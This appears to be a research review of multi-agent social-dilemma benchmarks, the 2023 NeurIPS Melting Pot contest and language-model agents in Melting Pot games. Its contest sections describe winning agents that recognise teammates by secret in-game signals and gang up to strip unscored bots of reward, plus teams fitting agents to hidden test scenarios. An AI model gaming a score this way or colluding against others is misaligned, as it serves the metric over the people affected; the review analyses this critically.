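JaxMARL has two environments with social dilemmas. Coin Game has the same rewards as Coins, and STORM resembles Melting Pot's "in the Matrix" games. Running 10,000 copies on an A100 card, Rutherford and colleagues measured 40 million steps per second for Coin Game and 15 million for STORM.

They recommend STORM over Coin Game for research on mixed motives because of a finding by Khan, Willi and colleagues in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023). Opponent shaping means acting so as to change how a co-player learns. Khan and colleagues found that simple strategies are enough to do this in Coin Game, so success there shows little. In a grid version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, their agent earned 22.4 per episode and its learning partner 21.5, while ordinary learners that trained together earned about 5.6 each. The co-players in these tests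 keep learning, unlike Melting Pot's bots. Pax, an open-source JAX library from 2023, also supports research on opponent shaping, and *Leading the Pack* (2023), on shaping several co-players at once, cites it.

Some JAX suites provide unfamiliar partners, but for games in which everyone shares one goal. *JaxAHT* scores an agent by dividing the team's return by the estimated best return with the same teammate, then averaging over the test teammates, with a 95% interval. On a single Nvidia A6000 card, 300 training runs of one algorithm took 126 minutes, compared with an estimated 202 hours for the older version run one at a time. A single run was about five times as fast. *Assistax* (2025) covers five tasks in which a robot assists a person.

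The newest suite for social dilemmas, *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), changes the rules of the game instead of the co-players. It extends Clean Up and Commons Harvest with hidden rules that agents have to work out. Melting Pot cannot test this ability because it changes only the co-players. In the new Clean Up, agents combine two tools in order, which gives 16 possible pairs, and seven of the pairs have different cleaning effects. The game can assign these effects in 16!/9! = 57,657,600 ways. It draws one assignment at the start of an episode and keeps it for five trials. The agents are language models that carry notes from one trial to the next. The speed of the game matters much less here, because five agents playing five trials of 400 steps need 10,000 replies from a language model.

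| Suite | Games | Players | What agents see | Speed | Held-out co-players and test protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melting Pot 2.0 | Over 50 substrates | 2–16 | Images | 2,700–12,000 steps/s for one copy of the games above | Yes, over 250 scenarios |
| SocialJax | 9 social dilemmas | 2–7 | 11 × 11 grid of codes | 0.6–3.4 million steps/s, 4,096 copies | No |
| JaxMARL | Coin Game and STORM, among others | 2 or more | Grid | 15–40 million steps/s, 10,000 copies | No |
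| OpenSocialJax | 2 with hidden rules | 5 | 11 × 11 view, sent as a prompt | Limited by the language models | No fixed set; one test mixes five different models |
| *JaxAHT* | 3 cooperative games | 2 in Overcooked | Game state, not images | Training 5–95 times faster than older code | Yes |
| Assistax | 5 robotics tasks | Robot and person | Robot and body positions | Not comparable | Yes, simulated people |

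*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* also ships test partners, for a version of Overcooked.

### Adding unfamiliar players to a fast suite

SocialJax trains agents quickly, but it has no standard test with unfamiliar co-players, so a researcher can badly misjudge the result. In SocialJax, common reward raised the return in Commons Harvest: Open from 67 to 420. In Melting Pot's 2021 version of the game, a similar gain disappeared when six unfamiliar players joined. SocialJax's Schelling diagram shows how much damage a single defector does, which suggests that the gain would disappear there too.

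With faster games, a researcher can train 20 populations and mix agents from different ones, which partly addresses the lack of unfamiliar co-players. But these co-players all come from the same training method, so none of them is likely to be a determined free rider or a grim reciprocator.

A proper background population would take more work. Melting Pot's own bots can't simply move over, because their networks read 88-by-88-pixel images and they learned on other maps. New bots could follow the original recipe of rewarding chosen events, and JAX makes parts of it easy:

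1. Train all the bots with networks of the same shape, and store their weights in one large array with a row for each bot.
2. At the start of each episode, draw a row number for every background place in every copy of the game. Each copy then has its own bots, and the card still runs the same instructions everywhere. With networks of different shapes, every copy would have to compute the actions of all the bots and throw most of them away.
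3. Write the controllers that switch a bot's goal without using "if". For the Clean Up bot that helps when two others are cleaning, let h be 1 if the count is at least two and 0 otherwise. The goal is then h × "clean" + (1 − h) × "eat".
4. Fix which places the bots take in each scenario, freeze their weights, and publish both with a version number.

SocialJax already mixes cooperators and defectors for its Schelling diagrams, so they could be the first two bots. Reciprocators are the most important bots to add, because they reward agents that notice how others behave.

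Simulating the million or so steps needed to run the test on Clean Up's nine scenarios would take under two seconds at the game's top speed, plus the time to run the networks. Reference scores take more compute because each exploiter needs its own training run. *JaxAHT*'s scoring rule would need to change. It measures the team's return, which would hide exploitation, and it divides by the best return, which can be zero or negative in a mixed-motive game.

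### Whether the copy is the same game

Rutherford and colleagues tested whether their rewritten games match the originals. For Hanabi, they replayed 10,000 recorded action sequences in their version and got the same states and returns. For the particle games, they ran 1,000 episodes with random actions, and all observations and rewards agreed to within 0.0001. For Overcooked, agents trained in the new version scored similarly in both. Their substitute for the StarCraft benchmark did not match, with some maps much harder and others much easier, so they gave it a new name, SMAX, and describe it as a different environment.

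STORM also differs from the Melting Pot games it imitates. Its map is 8 by 8 squares instead of the typical 23 by 15, and it has no walls. Players start with an empty inventory, so one "cooperate" object makes them pure cooperators, whereas in Melting Pot it gives them a mixture of 67% cooperate. The objects also change places between episodes. Rutherford and colleagues consider this change especially important, because agents can succeed without using memory if a game has too little randomness.

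Guo and colleagues say that SocialJax's scores can't be compared directly with Melting Pot's, because DeepMind's training code is not public and the agents see different things. Melting Pot's agents get images, while SocialJax's agents get a grid in which each object has its own number, so SocialJax's agents don't need to learn what an apple looks like. This difference may be smaller in practice than it seems, because all the academic entrants in the 2023 Melting Pot contest shrank each map square to a single pixel.

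The rules also differ between SocialJax and Melting Pot. In SocialJax's Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates with a defector receives −1 instead of 0, which makes cooperation riskier. The paper lists five players for this game in one place and four in another, while Melting Pot's version has eight. In SocialJax's Coop Mining, two to four players can mine gold together, while Melting Pot requires exactly two.

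The paper's account of Clean Up also contains a trap. It gives the chance of apple growth as

P = α · min(max((f − θ_d)/(θ_r − θ_d), 0), 1),

where f is the polluted share of the river and α is the maximum growth rate. It describes θ_d as the lower end of the pollution range and θ_r as the upper end. Apples would then grow faster in a dirtier river. The formula works only the other way round. With θ_d = 0.4 and θ_r = 0, for example, a river that is 10% polluted gives P = 0.75α, and one that is 40% polluted gives 0. A researcher should therefore copy the game from the published code and not from the paper.

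SocialJax reproduces the broad pattern of results from Melting Pot. In both suites, agents trained on their own reward earn nothing in Clean Up, and sharing reward greatly raises returns in Commons Harvest: Open. This is enough to justify developing a method in SocialJax, where trying an idea that fails takes hours instead of days. A claim about Melting Pot still needs final training and testing in Melting Pot itself.

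Games with the same name are not necessarily comparable either. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) also reports results on Clean Up and Commons Harvest. Its agents train for 5 million steps and see the whole map in the main experiments, or a window of 15 by 15 squares in others. An agent that sees the entire river can see how many others are cleaning it, and much of the original game's difficulty comes from lacking that information.

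## The 2023 NeurIPS Melting Pot contest

In the autumn of 2023, teams from outside DeepMind competed to build agents for four Melting Pot games. MIT, Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity, organized the contest for the NeurIPS conference, and AIcrowd ran the website and the tests. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024), the organizers' report, gives a turnout of more than 600 participants in over 100 teams. The winning team's agents followed hand-written programs and used no learning. In one game they recognized each other by an agreed signal and attacked everyone else.

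### What the organizers wanted to measure

Earlier contests had tested particular social skills, such as bargaining or teamwork without prior planning. In the conference programme, Trivedi and colleagues explained that Melting Pot combines mixed motives, unfamiliar co-players, several games and groups of more than seven players.

They called the target of the contest cooperative intelligence. Their informal definition is an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, in many environments and with many kinds of co-player. Social welfare here is the total reward of all N players, including the bots:

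w(π | M) = Σ Rᵢ(π | M), summed over the places i = 1 to N.

The formula that the organizers used for scoring is different:

CI(F) = average of R̄(F(M) | S) over the scenarios S.

F is a training method, F(M) is the focal population that it produces for substrate M, and R̄ is the usual focal per-capita return. Social welfare affects the score only through the choice of scenarios, because the organizers used only those in which an agent can achieve its goals while promoting welfare. But an agent may also be able to achieve the same goals in other ways. If focal players can earn 8 each by sharing with the bots and 9 each by driving them out, the scenario qualifies, and driving the bots out gets the higher score.

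The organizers did not expect this to matter much. They wrote in the announcement for entrants, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Melting Pot Contest 2023*, that agents would have to cooperate to earn a high return, for example by punishing defectors or settling on an outcome good for everyone.

They looked for games that were diverse and solvable and that required different kinds of cooperation. They chose four:

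| Substrate | Players | Public scenarios | Behaviour it might bring out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 8 | 6 | Reciprocity, deception, teaching, punishment, coalitions |
| Clean Up | 7 | 9 | Reciprocity, sharing, conventions, punishment, coalitions |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | 3 | Stubbornness, bargaining, coalitions, conventions |
| Territory: Rooms | 9 | 4 | Sharing, reciprocity, territoriality, resisting temptation |

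### Public scenarios, hidden scenarios and three phases

Entrants had the code and descriptions of the 22 public scenarios and could use them for any purpose, including training, so the ban on training with the test bots did not apply to these scenarios. The organizers built 51 new scenarios for the real test and kept the code and bots for these private. The hidden scenarios were of the same broad types as the public ones but varied the number of focal players and the mixture of bots. For example, some mixed reciprocators with bots that follow a convention.

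| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice generalization | 12 hidden, 3 per game | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final evaluation | All 51 hidden | 80 | 23 | 8 |

In the final phase, each team chose up to three of its earlier submissions, and the best of these counted. According to *Beyond the high score*, eight of the weaker submissions played only 20 episodes.

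Entrants could practise on part of the final test. The 12 hidden scenarios in the practice phase were among the final 51, and teams could submit twice a day for ten days, so each could try up to 20 versions of its agents on almost a quarter of the test. Teams could not see the bots, but they could keep any change that raised their score. Trivedi and colleagues also concluded that the hidden scenarios may have been more similar to the public ones than they had intended.

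### How to read the scores

AIcrowd told entrants that scores in each scenario were scaled so that the worst Melting Pot 2.0 baseline got 0 and the best got 1. These reference agents included a random agent and exploiters as well as the trained baselines. A team's score for a game was its average over that game's scenarios, and its final score was its average over the four games. The hidden scenarios did not exist when version 2.0 came out, so the organizers presumably had to run the reference agents on them.

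A final score above 1.0 is hard to reach because the best baseline can differ between scenarios. A single baseline would score 1.0 overall only if it was the best in every scenario. Eight teams scored above 1.0.

However, scores have no upper limit, so an average can hide large failures. Suppose one team scores 3.2 in one game and 0.4 in each of the other three, while another scores 1.05 in all four. The first team wins, 1.10 to 1.05, although it is far below the best baseline in three games. Similarly, the top two teams in the real contest did extremely well in a few games and very badly in others. Trivedi and colleagues wrote that they should have ranked the teams separately in each game.

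They checked the ranking in two other ways. The 95% confidence intervals of the top twelve teams barely overlapped. The interquartile mean over episodes gave the same order but put the teams much closer together, so extreme episodes account for part of the gaps. Both checks cover only the submitted agents and do not show whether a learned entry would score as well if its team trained it again.

### The leading teams

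Trivedi and colleagues report that the hand-written entry, from a team called Marlshmallows, won. Qin, Deng and Deng (2024) report in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Toward Mixed-Motivation Collaboration* that their team, rookie, came second. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* places three more of the entries it describes in the top six but doesn't give their exact ranks.

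| Team | Place | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Marlshmallows | 1st | A hand-written program for each game |
| rookie | 2nd | Learned team values, combined with hand-written strategies |
| Tess-v1 | Top six | Reinforcement learning with custom rewards |
| monkey_king | Top six | Hand-written rules for each game |
| MeltingTeam | Top six | Reinforcement learning with custom rewards and training in stages |

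At least one entry that combined reinforcement learning with imitation also beat the best baseline.

### The hand-written entries

A hand-written program first has to identify what is in the image. This is easy in Melting Pot because the game always draws each kind of object the same way. Team monkey_king's program checked the colour at a few fixed positions within each map square to work out what was there, including the colour of any player and the direction they faced.

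In Clean Up, the Marlshmallows agents first walk to the west wall and line up side by side. At step 35, the two agents in the line closest to the water become cleaners, and the others only pick apples from then on. All of them run the same program, so each can work out its job from its place in the line, without any messages. An agent that hasn't reached the wall by step 35 becomes an extra cleaner.

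The cleaners follow these rules:

- Leave the river after seeing no dirt for 20 steps.
- Also leave after seeing at least X other players in the water during the last 20 steps. X is 2 for one cleaner and 3 for the other.
- Go back to cleaning after 3 steps in the orchard without seeing an apple.

Because the two cleaners have different values of X, they don't both leave when a single bot joins them. If three altruistic visitors join them in the river, both correctly leave to eat. If the visitors never clean, each cleaner sees only its partner, so both keep working. If one reciprocating bot joins them, the cleaner with X = 2 sees two others and leaves, while the other stays beside the bot, as the scenario's description advises. The rules work less well with bots that wait for three cleaners, because only two focal players normally clean.

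Team monkey_king's agents also lined up, but by step 30, and divided the work according to how many teammates they saw:

| Focal players in the line | Roles |
|---|---|
| 2 | One eats and one cleans when needed |
| 3 | One always cleans and two eat |
| 4 or more | One always cleans, one cleans when needed and the rest eat |

Independent draws normally penalize specialists. Both programs avoid this penalty because their agents start as identical copies and specialize after counting each other.

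In Territory: Rooms, the Marlshmallows agents open with a fixed sequence of turns and shots of the claiming beam, which paints walls. A neighbour that does not do the same must be a bot. An agent can typically see only four of the other eight players at the start, so the program also checks players that meet later. When two players first see each other, each has to fire its claiming beam once. A focal agent uses the beam only for this greeting and has only eight players to greet, so any player that fires it more than eight times must be a bot.

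Once they know who is who, the agents take over the map:

1. Each agent walks to the nearest wall that nobody owns or that a bot owns, and claims it by touching it.
2. From step 70, or earlier if a bot enters its room, it goes on the offensive and starts breaking through walls to reach more of them.
3. It finds its way with breadth-first search, which checks the squares one step away, then two steps away, and so on, so the first route it finds is the shortest. It treats any square that a bot could zap as an obstacle.
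4. It remembers when each bot last fired and attacks during the delay before the bot can fire again.
5. If it is injured or has just fired, it runs to the reachable spot farthest from every visible bot.

Team monkey_king wrote a more patient agent. Until step 35 it paints the walls of its own room and leaves the opposite room alone. It then stands in the middle and watches. If someone repaints its walls, it paints its own walls and the offender's. If someone tries to break in, it waits at the damaged wall and zaps the intruder. From step 100, it also claims neighbouring walls that nobody owns. From step 200, it invades the room above if most of that room's walls are unclaimed.

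In the Prisoner's Dilemma game, the agents of the winning team, Marlshmallows, collect red objects whenever they see any, take green ones only if there are no red ones, and start an encounter once they hold two of a colour. Red is the "defect" colour, so these agents mostly defected, even with each other. An agent with two red objects plus its starting inventory plays 75% defect. Two such agents earn 1.69 each per encounter, but would earn 2.69 each if they had each picked up two green objects instead. Unsurprisingly, of the eight entries that the organizers analysed closely, the winner did worst in this game. Team monkey_king's agents collected five objects before starting an encounter and cooperated until they had experienced repeated defections.

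**Allelopathic Harvest.** Both programs always plant red, even for agents that prefer green berries. The Marlshmallows agents walk to the nearest ripe berry, or recolour the nearest unripe plant if they see no ripe ones, and zap any green player within range on the way. The team submitted separate versions for agents that prefer red and agents that prefer green, using two of its three final places. Team monkey_king's agents first look for a green or blue player to zap, checking that the beam won't also hit a red or grey one. If there is nobody to zap, they replant if they can, and otherwise head in the direction with the highest total value of ripe berries, counting distant berries less.

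### The learned entries

The learning teams also built a great deal of human knowledge into their agents.

**Team rookie** split each image into its 11 by 11 map squares and trained a neural network to name what each square shows, using hand-labeled images from 1,000 random moments of play. A second network with a memory then estimated a value Qᵢ for each of agent i's possible actions, which is the reward the team of agents can expect after that action.

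Training used value decomposition networks (VDN), the method that SocialJax's experiments also tried. It adds up the individual estimates into a team total,

Q_tot = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Q_n,

and trains the network to reduce the squared error

(r + γ · max Q_tot′ − Q_tot)²,

where r is the total reward of all the agents at this step, γ is the discount, and max Q_tot′ is the highest team total available in the next situation. Suppose that four agents' estimates are 3, 2, 2 and 1, so the total is 8. One agent then eats an apple, r is 1, and the best total in the next situation is 9. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 9 = 9.91. The total was 1.91 too low, so training raises all four estimates, including that of an agent that was at the river and ate nothing. Because the total is a simple sum, each agent can choose its own best action in a test and the team total will still be as high as possible.

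A team that trains this way never meets a free rider. Qin and colleagues therefore added simple scripted bots to the training games:

| Game | Learning agents in training | Added bots | Players in the real game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allelopathic Harvest | 6 | 2 | 16 |
| Clean Up | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Territory: Rooms | 1 | 0 | 9 |

In Clean Up, the bot ate apples but never cleaned the river, so the learners had to move between the river and the orchard. The team also penalized agents for standing in open space, in an empty orchard or in a clean river. The entry ranked first in Clean Up on the leaderboard. VDN did poorly on the harder SocialJax games, so the bot and the penalties may have mattered more than VDN. The team did not publish a test without the bot and the penalties.

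In the other games, rookie relied on what it called prior strategies, hand-written rules that limited the network's choices. In Territory, the agents first painted only the middle of the wall in each of the four directions, and treated anyone who did the same as a teammate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the program assigned each agent to cooperate or defect when it entered the map. Defectors could not start an encounter, which kept them from defecting against each other. In Allelopathic Harvest, the agents were supposed to turn blue, an unpopular colour, to identify themselves once the field had a single colour. But the team had swapped the codes for red and blue and didn't notice until the last day. It scored badly in that game but still came second overall.

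**Tess-v1** used PPO and relied mainly on reward shaping, which means rewarding useful steps along the way as well as the final result. In Allelopathic Harvest, an agent got 1 for eating a berry, 1 for planting red and 1 for zapping anyone who planted another colour. It lost 1 for planting another colour itself. The agents zapped too much, so the team reduced that reward to 0.5 and raised the one for eating to 1.25. Self-play did not work because every agent eventually planted red, which left no one to zap, and the agents unlearned zapping. The team instead filled 8 of the 16 places with agents that acted at random, and later 12.

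In Clean Up, whenever anyone ate an apple, Tess-v1 also rewarded the agents that had cleaned in the last ten steps. This taught agents to clean where it helped apples grow, instead of firing the cleaning beam as often as possible. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the team gave a reward of 30 for each cooperative encounter and used a discount factor of 0.95. Players leave the map for 50 steps after an encounter, and at that discount, a reward 50 steps away counts 8% as much as an immediate one. In Territory, the agents trained in four games at once. In three of them, one agent learned to explore while the others did nothing, and in the fourth, nine agents played together.

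**MeltingTeam** started from the recipe in the Melting Pot 2.0 report and combined two standard actor-critic methods, A2C and IMPALA, with PopArt. It gave agents personas, some rewarded when the group did well and others when it did badly, and each agent picked one at random at the start of an episode. The team also tried a critic that could see the whole game, which slowed training with no clear gain, and bots from the public scenarios, which slowed it without helping much. Switching between scenarios during training made it unstable because the size of the rewards varied so much between them.

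Its agents learned Territory in stages. A single agent first learned to break walls and claim resources while eight others stood still. Then two copies of that agent trained together, with rewards for zapping and penalties for being zapped. Adding a third or fourth learner helped little. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the team wanted its agents to cooperate with one another and defect against everyone else, but did not find a way to use the images to distinguish the two groups. Instead, it trained them to cooperate with everyone by rewarding mutual cooperation with 3 and any other outcome with 0.

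Four of the five teams, including both learning teams that used shaped rewards, decided in advance that their agents would plant red in Allelopathic Harvest. But one of the game's three public scenarios puts the focal players in a population that plants green. Agents that always plant red choose the wrong color in that scenario, but they don't have to work out which color to agree on when they are the majority, so the strategy can still raise an entry's average score across scenarios.

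### How focal agents treated the bots

Trivedi and colleagues watched videos of the top twelve submissions and compared the focal players' returns with those of the bots around them. Submissions with high focal returns often left the bots with low returns. The gap was especially large for the hand-written and rule-based submissions.

One recorded episode of Territory starts with two focal agents near a single bot. The focal agents work together to remove the bot permanently from the game, then divide the territory between themselves. This counts as a success under Melting Pot's scoring, even though the bot gets nothing.

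The same kind of recognition was less harmful in Clean Up. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes an episode in which the bots clean the river if a focal agent starts to. The focal agents line up to recognize each other, get the bots to start cleaning, and then leave to eat apples for the rest of the game. It is less clear whether this is exploitation, since a cleaner river also lets the bots eat.

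These signals were within the rules. The organizers banned messages between agents but allowed them to communicate through their actions in the game, and AIcrowd's *MeltingPot Challenge 2023 Official Rules* let entrants design their agents however they liked as long as the agents did not connect to anything outside during a test. The organizers had assumed that learned agents would not exploit the difference between focal players and bots, and had not considered hand-written ones. Agents that train only among themselves have no reason to learn such signals because they never meet an outsider, but a person who has read the rules knows that there will be outsiders whose reward does not count. MeltingTeam's plan for the Prisoner's Dilemma suggests that some teams that trained their agents would also have exploited the difference if they could.

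The organizers mainly suggested that a later contest use more varied scenarios and more than one measure of social welfare, such as the bots' average return.

### Time, computing power and two attempts a day

Entrants trained their agents on their own computers, so the organizers tried to reduce the computation that training required. Shrinking each map square from 8 by 8 pixels to a single pixel cut the image from 23,232 numbers to 363. The organizers found that this made no significant difference to performance, and supplied code for it. They also offered up to $50,000 in computing credits to groups that were under-represented or lacked the necessary equipment.

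Several teams still ran short of memory or time. Rookie had to shorten its image network to fit into its graphics card's memory. MeltingTeam ran out of time for several ideas, including a reward that would change with the dominant berry colour. A script needs no training run, so its author can fix a fault and test the new version within a day.

Each focal agent in the tests was limited to one virtual processor core and 3 GB of memory. In the development phase, a population had to finish four episodes of a scenario within 15 minutes, which left an average of under four minutes per episode to run the game and all its players. This time limit favoured small networks and simple programs.

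Teams could make two submissions a day, or about 160 between 31 August and 18 November. Each submission was scored on four episodes per scenario. The random error in a scenario's average is about 4.5 times as large with 4 episodes as with 80, so a small improvement on the leaderboard could easily be luck. Teams could tune their agents better by running the public scenarios themselves as often as they liked, but this also encouraged them to fit the agents to those scenarios.

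### What the result means for learned agents

Trivedi and colleagues see the success of the deep reinforcement learning entries as significant progress, but the contest is better evidence that human knowledge of a game helps than that any learning method has become better at playing with unfamiliar partners. Teams with modest equipment beat baselines that DeepMind had trained for a billion steps per agent. However, they had weeks to adjust their agents to four games, while the baselines came from one training recipe used for about 50. None of the five teams described here relied on the game's own reward alone. Tess-v1 and MeltingTeam wrote new rewards for every game, and rookie wrote rules for most of them.

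The scripts succeeded because their programmers could watch an episode, find the mistake and correct exactly that, and because the rules of all four games are fairly easy for a person to understand. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that trained models might have done better if the rules had been more intricate. They may be right, but the contest did not include such a game. The scripts were also strongest where the agents could recognize copies of themselves, which helps less when a single focal player joins a group of bots. Separate scores for visitor and resident scenarios would show how much of the winners' lead depended on having teammates.

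## Language-model agents in the Melting Pot grid worlds

The winning agents in the 2023 contest followed programs written by people who understood the rules. Researchers can also explain the rules to a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and let it play. The model needs no practice on the game, and its training text probably covered prisoner's dilemmas, overfishing and free riders.

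Melting Pot wasn't built for language-model agents. At every step, an agent receives an image of 23,232 numbers and must choose an action. A model that takes three seconds to reply would need 50 minutes to control one player for a 1,000-step episode, and about 95 years to complete the billion steps used to train each baseline agent. Language-model agents therefore don't learn from reward over many episodes, and they have to keep whatever they find out about their co-players in their notes on the current game.

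### From pixels to text and back

Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, built language-model agents for Commons Harvest. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent of the same name that forms guesses about a co-player's strategy and tests them. Both systems work in four stages:

1. **Describe the scene.** Cross and colleagues cut the image into map squares and compare each one with hand-labelled pictures of every object, including players facing each way. The program then lists the coordinates of each kind of object. Mosquera and colleagues first tried a grid of symbols, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had trouble reasoning about positions in it, so they switched to sentences that state what is where.
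2. **Add memories.** The Hypothetical Minds agent keeps a list of where it last saw each object and at which step, along with the result of every past encounter. Mosquera and colleagues store all observations in a searchable database. After every 30 observations, the model writes three questions about them and three insights, which also go into the database.
3. **Choose a high-level action.** In Commons Harvest, the model can go to a position, explore, stay put or immobilize a named player. In the matrix games, it can move to a square or fire at an opponent, and it usually plans three to six such actions at once.
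4. **Carry it out.** In Hypothetical Minds, a path-finding algorithm called A* works out the shortest route around the walls and turns it into single steps. In the matrix games it also steers around objects of the wrong colour, since picking one up by accident would change the player's mixture.

Here is how one step might look in Clean Up. The program gives the model a text like this, invented for the example:

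> It is step 240. You are at row 16, column 9, facing north. You have eaten 14 apples. You can see one apple at (12, 7) and the player Blue at (13, 11). You remember seeing dirt at (4, 6), (4, 7) and (5, 6) at step 215, when Red was the only player cleaning. You can go to a square, pick an apple, clean the river or zap a player.

The model might reason that one cleaner cannot keep the apples growing and choose "clean the river at (5, 6)". The path-finder picks (6, 6) as the place to stand, ten squares north and three west of the agent. It sends 13 moves and one shot of the cleaning beam to the game, so a single reply from the model covers 14 steps. If Blue reaches the river first, the agent still walks there unless the programmer has built in a way to interrupt it.

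The programmer's choices also affect the score. Only some of the 13-step routes pass through the apple at (12, 7), so the path-finder, not the model, determines whether the agent eats on its way to work.

In OpenSocialJax, their 2026 suite with hidden rules, Guo and colleagues query the model at every step for a single move, turn or shot, without using a path-finder. The prompt includes a small labelled map and a list of what each available action would do at that step. If the reply has the wrong format, the agent stands still for that step.

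The three studies put their agents among very different co-players:

| Study | Games | Models | Runs | Co-players | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquera and colleagues | Commons Harvest | GPT-4 for actions, GPT-3.5 for most of the rest | 10 per condition | Copies of the same agent; official bots in one condition | The bots themselves |
| Cross and colleagues | Four substrates, 30 scenarios | GPT-4 | 5 per scenario | Official bots only | PPO, OPRE and three other language-model agents |
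| Guo and colleagues | Variants of Clean Up and Commons Harvest | Eight recent models | 3 per model and game | Copies of the same model, or four other models | A scripted greedy player |

### Cooperative instructions in Commons Harvest

In Mosquera and colleagues' main experiments, three agents shared a map with six patches of apples. The agents knew how the apples regrow, including that an emptied patch is lost, but nobody told them the best policy. Agents given no personality earned the most, followed by agents told to be selfish and then agents told to be cooperative.

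The cooperative agents rarely used the zapping beam, even when it was the only way to stop another player from stripping a patch. Mosquera and colleagues conclude that the models equate cooperation with not attacking. The instructions hardly changed how often agents moved towards the last apple of a patch, which is the most important decision in this game.

All three players ran on the same system, so these experiments resemble Melting Pot's universalization test more than a test with unfamiliar co-players. In another experiment, the experimenters told everyone that one agent, Pedro, was entirely selfish. The other two directed 86% of their attacks at Pedro, compared with about 50% if they had chosen targets at random. The agents could act on a warning about a co-player, but they did not have to discover the danger themselves.

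In the only condition with held-out players, two language-model agents shared the map with two bots from an official scenario, which harvest greedily and attack. The bots earned more on average, although they moved only half as often as the agents. In half of the ten runs, at least one agent earned more than one of the bots. Mosquera and colleagues give conflicting accounts of who took more of the last apples. They write in the text that the agents did, but in a chart's caption that the bots did. Only the caption fits their conclusion that the agents sometimes held back.

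No trained agents were tested as focal players on the same map, and the published Melting Pot scores are not comparable because the bots' speed was changed. More runs would have been expensive, since a run on the full map cost $7 to $16 on average and took two to four hours.

### Guessing a co-player's strategy

Hypothetical Minds is the more thorough test of meeting strangers. Its central part imitates theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and intend. In the two-player matrix games, it goes through these steps after every encounter:

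1. The model infers what the opponent played from its own inventory and the reward, because it can't see the opponent's inventory.
2. The program checks which of the stored guesses about the opponent's strategy had predicted that choice and updates their scores.
3. If no guess has earned enough trust, the model writes a new one, such as "always plays scissors". It sees the best earlier guesses and can improve on them.
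4. The model predicts the opponent's next choice and picks the counter to it.

A guess with score V is updated by

V ← V + 0.3 · (r − V),

where r is 1 after a correct prediction and −1 after a wrong one. A new guess starts at 0. With correct predictions, its score rises to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76. The agent trusts a guess once its score reaches 0.7, which therefore takes four correct predictions in a row. A single mistake always ends that trust, because even a perfect score of 1 falls to 0.4. This makes the agent quick to reconsider when an opponent changes strategy. It also saves money, since the agent makes eight calls to the model per encounter while it is still searching and two once it trusts a guess.

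Cross and colleagues compared Hypothetical Minds with three simpler agents that use the same prompts and path-finder. One reasons briefly before acting, one also reviews its own failures, and one, called PlanReAct, writes a plan first. PlanReAct is Hypothetical Minds without the guess-testing part. The table gives average rewards in some of the scenarios.

| What the bots do | Hypothetical Minds | Best simpler language agent | PPO | OPRE |
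|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Running with Scissors, two players** | | | | |
| Always rock | 50.5 | 17.9 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Counter the agent's last choice | 23.2 | 21.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| **Running with Scissors, eight players** | | | | |
| All play scissors | 32.1 | 11.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| **Collaborative Cooking: Asymmetric** | | | | |
| Skilled partner | 628.3 | 402.9 | 244.0 | 21.5 |
| Partner never moves | 426.8 | 398.1 | 0.0 | 62.0 |
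| **Prisoner's Dilemma, two players** | | | | |
| Cooperate | 78.7 | 87.2 | 40.0 | 102.5 |
| Defect | 21.9 | 24.0 | 9.1 | 34.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 52.5 | 42.2 | 15.4 | 37.4 |

Hypothetical Minds had the best average in 20 of the 30 scenarios, including all nine in two-player Running with Scissors. OPRE was best in eight of the ten Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios. Cross and colleagues say in one place that their agent significantly outperforms reinforcement learning in every environment, but their own table contradicts this.

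The guess-testing clearly helps against opponents with a fixed habit. Against the bot that always plays rock, PlanReAct earned 15.6, less than a third of what Hypothetical Minds earned. But against the bot that counters the agent's last choice, the gap between 23.2 and 21.1 is well within the noise of five episodes. Removing parts of the system one at a time showed that GPT-4 could sometimes find the right strategy by reasoning alone, but not reliably.

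GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, an open model from Meta. Nobody seems to have repeated the 30-scenario test with models from 2025 or 2026, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models could do.

### Whether the comparison with reinforcement learning was fair

The Hypothetical Minds agent had several advantages over the trained agents. It received a list of every square it could walk on and labelled objects instead of pixels, and the path-finder handled its movement. Its prompt contained the payoff table, advice to collect at least five objects before an encounter, and a warning that waiting in the middle of the map was a bad strategy.

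The prompt also included hints about the bots, although Cross and colleagues stress that the agent did not know which strategies its opponents might play. In Running with Scissors, the prompt said that opponents almost always collect one type of object, that they might play the same thing every time, and that "you are just playing an algorithm". In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it said that the other player would always collect only one type. Agents trained in self-play have to learn such things from experience, if they can.

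The reinforcement learning baselines were also weak. Cross and colleagues trained PPO for 100 million steps, a tenth of the usual budget, and took OPRE's scores from the Melting Pot 2.0 report. Hypothetical Minds won by the widest margins in Running with Scissors and Collaborative Cooking, where those baselines had scored close to random play.

OPRE had learned the Prisoner's Dilemma and usually outscored Hypothetical Minds there. The scenario with a constant defector shows why. The best plan is simply to defect, so understanding the opponent better gains nothing, yet OPRE earned 34.5 and Hypothetical Minds 21.9. Cross and colleagues explain that their agent often walked across the map for objects it could have picked up nearby, so the gap reflects less efficient movement rather than weaker social skill.

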